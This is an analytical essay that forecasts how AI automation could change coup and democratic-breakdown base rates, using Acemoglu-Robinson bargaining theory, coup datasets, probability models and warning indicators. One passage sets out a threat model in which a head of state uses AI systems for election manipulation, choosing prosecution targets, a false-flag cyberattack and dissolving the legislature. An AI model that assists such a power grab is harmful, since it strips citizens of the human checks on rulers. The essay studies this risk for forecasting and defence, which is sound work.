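People whose leverage is fading could try to exchange it for something that lasts. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the theory behind this advice in a 2000 article and in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They asked why nineteenth-century elites in countries such as Britain gave poorer people the vote instead of money. They argue that poorer people can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for instance during a slump. An elite can promise to share its wealth, but people expect it to stop paying once the threat has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so it gives poorer people continuing influence.

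A simple version shows the mechanism. Suppose sharing the wealth is worth 1 unit a year to the citizens, and each year counts for 0.9 of the year before. Under a mere promise they receive it this year, and afterwards only in years when they can threaten again, which happens with probability *q*. The promise is then worth

1 + 0.9*q* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 + 9*q*.

A lasting right to the same benefit is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose an uprising is worth 4 to the citizens after subtracting their losses. If *q* is 0.5, the promise is worth 5.5 and the citizens accept it, but if *q* is 0.1, it is worth 1.9 and only the vote will satisfy them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Imperial Germany, whose well-organised socialists were a constant threat, built a welfare state without becoming fully democratic.

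Automation could push *q* towards zero permanently. A promise would then be worth only this year's payment, and the engineers, soldiers and chip workers whom a government needs today would do better to demand rules than bonuses. American dockworkers have made both kinds of bargain. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers bring in machinery in return for about $29 million in guaranteed pay and early pensions, and containers later eliminated most of the work. The East Coast union has used its bargaining power to keep people on the machines, but only until 2030, when it will have to negotiate again.

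The theory is difficult to apply to AI. The vote lasted partly because governments still needed the citizens who had won it, and a ruler who no longer needs them may repeal it. If the chance of repeal each year is *r*, a right otherwise worth 10 is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9(1 − *r*)). When *r* is 5 per cent, that is about 6.9, still far more than a promise is worth. When *r* is 30 per cent, it is 2.7, less than the uprising was worth.

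People who bargain now should therefore ask for institutions that someone will still be able to defend later. A rule that only human police may use force inside the country offers more lasting protection than a generous pension law, because it preserves a group of people who can refuse orders. Divided control of weapons, as with the dual keys for Thor missiles, might be better still, since it does not depend on the weaker party keeping its strength.

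The people with the most leverage may not want to use it for the public's benefit. Samsung's chip workers used theirs to win bonuses. Forethought suggests that AI researchers form a coalition, agree on which uses of their work they will not support, and enforce that agreement through individual pledges and boycotts while their employers still need them. The model for this coalition is the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the Manhattan Project helped found in 1945. The scientists supported the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons under civilian instead of military control.

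They won that law within a year of the bomb's first use, when their prestige was at its height, and civilian control has lasted. But the act let the military have the weapons only if the president directed it, which moved the decision from the generals to the president. No president since has needed anyone else's agreement.

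## Whether historical base rates of coups still apply

People have done the fighting and paperwork behind every seizure of power so far, so the historical rates of coups and democratic breakdown come from a world in which rulers needed cooperation. A forecaster who applies these rates to a period of partial automation has to decide how much of that need remains. The forecaster also has to choose which rate to start from, and the possible rates differ by a factor of ten or more.

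### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They merged 14 earlier lists, checked the doubtful entries against press reports, and kept 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. More than two-thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and the Americas. Europe had 12, four of which succeeded.

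Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s. They fell from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year after 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of power, reports 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024 in updated data. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* records 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). These counts give about 4 attempts and 2 successful coups per 100 country-years.

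Most recent coups have been in Africa. Index on Censorship reports that Powell and Thyne counted 13 attempts there from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. Across the continent's 54 countries, that is about 5 successful coups per 100 countries a year, more than double the world average since 1950. In late 2025 soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, while an attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to Africa Defense Forum. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger. They also announced "substantial revisions" to the data, so the past rates may change.

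Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never led to visible action, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They also leave out executive coups, such as Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress. That is a serious gap here, because Davidson told AXRP that AI's first effect would be to make executive coups more plausible. Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Coup d'état* gives an estimate of 148 attempted self-coups, another name for executive coups, between 1946 and the start of 2021, including 38 in democracies.

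The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts more kinds of event and lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them.

### Rich democracies and slow breakdown

Rich democracies have almost no history of coups. In "Modernization: Theories and Facts" (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that 32 democracies had spent a combined 736 years with incomes above Argentina's 1975 level and none had collapsed in that time, while 39 of 69 poorer democracies had.

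A record of no collapses in 736 years suggests that the risk was low, but not that it was zero. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of such a record would be 0.999⁷³⁶, or about 48 per cent. If it were 0.4 per cent, the chance would still be about 5 per cent. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the record whether the annual risk was 0.4 per cent or 0.004 per cent.

Slow breakdown has become more common while coups have become rarer. The V-Dem Institute asks country experts to rate elections, courts and freedoms around the world. It counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, according to a summary in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*. For the first time in over 50 years, it did not class the United States as a liberal democracy, its highest category. V-Dem's own *Democracy Report 2026* describes the growth of presidential power there as the most rapid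 in modern history but finds elections largely unaffected so far. Italy and the United Kingdom are also backsliding, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented*, although outright breakdown is more typical of countries that became democratic in recent decades.

In "How Democracies Prevail" (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues at V-Dem measured separately how often democratic decline begins and how often it ends in breakdown. They counted 59 episodes of serious decline since 1993, of which 36 had led to breakdown. Since 1900, only about one democracy in five has escaped breakdown once decline had begun. The leaders in those episodes depended on soldiers, officials and workers for everything they did, so that dependence was evidently a weak defence against backsliding.

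The table gives rough yearly rates for different groups of cases.

| Group of cases | What happened | Yearly rate per country |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950–2024 | 491 coup attempts | About 4% |
| All countries, 1950–2024 | 245 successful coups | About 2% |
| Africa, 2021–23 | 8 successful coups | About 5% |
| Democracies, 1946–2020 | 38 attempted self-coups | Roughly 1%, if there were 50 democracies on average |
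| Rich democracies, 1951–90 | No collapses | 0%, though a true rate of 0.4% is possible |

### How often people try and how often they succeed

A yearly rate of successful coups is the product of two numbers,

h = a × s,

where *a* is the chance that somebody attempts a coup in a given year and *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. For the world since 1950, that is 4 per cent × 50 per cent = 2 per cent. AI could change either number, and the two are linked. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success, since failure can mean prison, exile or death.

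Suppose plotters act only when they have at least an even chance of winning, and that in one country their chance each year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 per cent. They act in one year out of six and win 55 per cent of the time. If AI adds ten points to their chance each year, they act in one year out of three and win 60 per cent of the time. Successful coups become more than twice as common, although the success rate rises by only five points.

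In a second country, the plotters' chances of success range from 0 to 45 per cent, so nobody ever attempts a coup and the historical rate is zero. Raising those chances by the same ten points would lead to an attempt in about one year out of nine. These invented frequencies are far too high for a real democracy, but they show that a country can have no history of coup attempts whether its plotters are just short of acting or nowhere near it.

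A success rate close to one half is poor evidence about whether coups are becoming easier. Powell and Thyne noted that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, but if the true rate were one half, 12 or more would succeed by chance about 12 per cent of the time. A change in the number of attempts would be more informative.

In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani needed soldiers to fight jihadist insurgents, and their anger made a coup attempt more likely. He took power in 2023 promising to defeat the insurgents, but casualties then rose. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that junior officers and frontline troops bore the burden of the war with little say in how the army fought it. On 29 August 2026, "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" attacked an airbase in the capital, according to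 state media quoted in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026).

The coup attempt failed because other armed people backed the president. His presidential guard had received the best equipment and the safest postings, and the loyalists regained control only with the help of Russian troops, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). The foreign troops did not share the frontline soldiers' grievances, and an automated guard would have no grievances. Automation could thus make coups against an existing dictator rarer, so fewer coups might mean only that rulers had become harder to remove.

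The dependences examined in earlier sections bear very differently on the two numbers.

| People needed | Effect on whether anyone tries | Effect on holding power for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Plotters have to approach officers who may report them | Usually decisive |
| Weapon operators | Fewer people to approach as each runs more machines | Decisive if machines supply most of the force |
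| Officials | A president needs a few willing signers | Small in a military coup, larger in an executive one |
| AI engineers and security staff | Plotters risk being noticed when they misuse a model | They could revoke access in the first hours |
| Grid operators | Small | They could cause trouble within hours, unless under guard |
| Data-centre staff and chip makers | Small | Almost none, as shortages take months or years |
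| Foreign suppliers | Fear of sanctions may deter officers | Small, except for rented computing |

Chip makers can do little to change a coup success rate that depends on the first seven days. Their refusal to cooperate could shorten a ruler's time in power, but these coup counts do not measure that. Dependence on the chip industry is therefore a poor reason to expect the old coup rates to still apply.

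### Reasons to keep the old rates

Soldiers usually decide whether a coup succeeds, and in late 2026 nearly all soldiers are still human. Many attempts would also come from people with no special access to AI, as in Niger, where the mutineers reportedly lacked ammunition and reinforcements.

AI might also help governments prevent coups. Software that finds suspicious patterns in messages could expose plotters before they acted, which would lower the number of attempts. It is not obvious that plotters would gain more from AI than the people looking for them, unless the plotters already controlled the government.

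Earlier inventions offer some support for still using historical base rates. Television, helicopters and mobile phones all changed how plotters worked, yet coup attempts became rarer over the same decades. A forecaster who discarded the record each time a new device appeared would probably have done worse than one who kept it. But none of those inventions could replace soldiers, so the comparison holds only while soldiers remain necessary.

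### Reasons to abandon them

A plotter may need only a small force, as in Ghana, and AI could help him long before machines did any fighting. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, in which soldiers play no part, a head of state centralises AI development under a new agency and keeps personal access to its best systems. These systems help his party win landslides, select opponents to prosecute, and carry out a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power so that he can invoke emergency powers. He finally dissolves the legislature, and hardly anybody is left who can stop him.

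AI's ability to persuade people on this scale is uncertain. When asked for evidence in the AXRP interview, Davidson recalled a few studies, including one of AI comments on Reddit. But winning approval from strangers online is much easier than persuading a colonel to break his oath. Legal research and choosing whom to prosecute seem closer to what AI can already do, and a president's staff could use it for both without persuading anyone.

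Upheaval could raise the number of coup attempts even while every soldier is still human. Davidson and colleagues cite research linking political instability to coups, and polarisation to democratic backsliding. In Madagascar, weeks of youth protests preceded the coup of October 2025, in which the elite CAPSAT unit removed President Andry Rajoelina, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. The same unit had helped bring him to power in 2009, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab*.

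The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) sorts the causes of the 2025 coups into structural conditions, political dynamics and immediate triggers. Mass job losses caused by AI could plausibly fall into any of these categories.

Coup risk may also depend on how many supporters a leader needs. *Coups* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, extends selectorate theory and concludes that coups are likely when the winning coalition is small or intermediate, close to the size at which its members benefit least. Democracies have large coalitions, so if automation gradually reduced the number of supporters a leader needed, a democracy might pass through this range while its leader still needed many people. The result is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on automation.

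The hardest objection to answer with data is that a would-be ruler can wait to attempt a coup until he no longer needs soldiers. The timing of attempts would then not be random, and a forecaster could infer very little from a quiet decade before that point about the risk in the year after it.

### A weighted estimate

A forecaster can combine these two views without choosing between them. Let *w* be the chance that the dependence still binds in a given year, meaning that a would-be ruler would fail if the people he needed refused. Let h_past be the yearly rate of successful power grabs while it binds, and h_auto the rate once it has failed. Then

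h = w × h_past + (1 − w) × h_auto.

With invented values of 0.1 per cent for h_past, 2 per cent for h_auto and 0.9 for *w*,

h = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.29%,

which is nearly three times the historical figure. The 0.1 per cent fits the record of rich democracies, and the 2 per cent happens to match the worldwide rate of successful coups since 1950. The example therefore assumes that a rich democracy whose leader no longer needed people would be about as vulnerable as the average country has been. No data exist for h_auto, and it could be much higher.

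Over two-thirds of the result comes from the one chance in ten that the dependence has already failed. The table changes only that chance.

| Chance that the dependence has failed | Yearly rate | Compared with the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | The same |
| 1% | 0.12% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 0.20% | About twice |
| 10% | 0.29% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 50% | 1.05% | 10.5 times |

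Even for someone who is 95 per cent sure that rulers still need people, the old rate would be only about half of the right one. Better historical data would not help much. Halving the historical rate, h_past, lowers the estimate from 0.29 to about 0.25 per cent, whereas halving the chance that rulers no longer need people lowers it to just under 0.2 per cent.

The formula is too simple because it treats dependence as all or nothing. Upheaval and AI advice could raise h_past while the dependence still holds, and if they doubled h_past, the estimate would be 0.38 per cent. The rate might also be highest just after the dependence failed, because anyone who had been waiting for that moment would then act.

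The values also differ between countries and between plotters. In 2026 *w* is surely closer to one for a colonel without access to AI than for the president of a country that leads in AI. In a country like Niger, h_past is far higher than in a rich democracy, and h_auto could be lower than h_past if it counted only coups against the ruler, since machines would be protecting him. Davidson expects China and Russia to face a very large risk of an executive coup in the long run, because their leaders have already taken many of the necessary steps. In such cases, forecasting when a country will lose the last people able to take power back matters more than forecasting a seizure of power.

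### Signs that the dependence is ending

Forecasters should revise the estimate every year because it depends heavily on *w*. Regular revision is especially important because forecasts of how long the dependence will last differ by decades. Forecasters can observe some of the evidence they need.

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | What would lower *w* |
|---|---|---|
| People per armed drone, including repair crews | Up to six for the smallest drones | One or fewer in police or internal security units |
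| Drones per operator | Five bombers under one pilot in one Ukrainian unit | One commander directing hundreds without approving each strike |
| Staff per data centre | About one planned job for every 8 or 9 megawatts at SpaceX's Texas campus | A large AI site running for months with nobody inside |
| Robots built without people | None, as people run every humanoid factory | A factory whose robots replace themselves as they wear out |
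| AI research without people | None at Anthropic in August 2026 | A leading model that AI designed and trained alone |
| Rules that require crews or approval | Patchy, and a president can rewrite some of them alone | A government dropping them for weapons used at home |

Tests would give earlier warning than staff numbers that an organisation needs fewer people. An army could run an exercise with nine-tenths of a drone unit's staff at home, and a legislature could ask for the result. A strike that didn't reduce a data centre's output would also show, unintentionally, that the centre could run without the strikers.

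Military secrecy will hide some of these signs, especially the number of operators per weapon, and the people who might misuse the weapons have the most reason for secrecy. Staffing of power stations and commercial data centres is easier to see. The clearest sign would be machines carrying out an order that large numbers of soldiers or officials had refused, but that warning would come late.

One moderately strong sign can change the estimate substantially. Suppose a forecaster sets *w*, the probability that the dependence still binds, at 0.9, and then sees something three times as likely if the dependence has failed as if it still binds. The odds that it binds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so *w* falls to 0.75 and the estimated yearly coup rate doubles to about 0.58 per cent. A company's video of robots building robots would not count as such a sign, because companies release such videos whether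 or not technicians are standing off camera.
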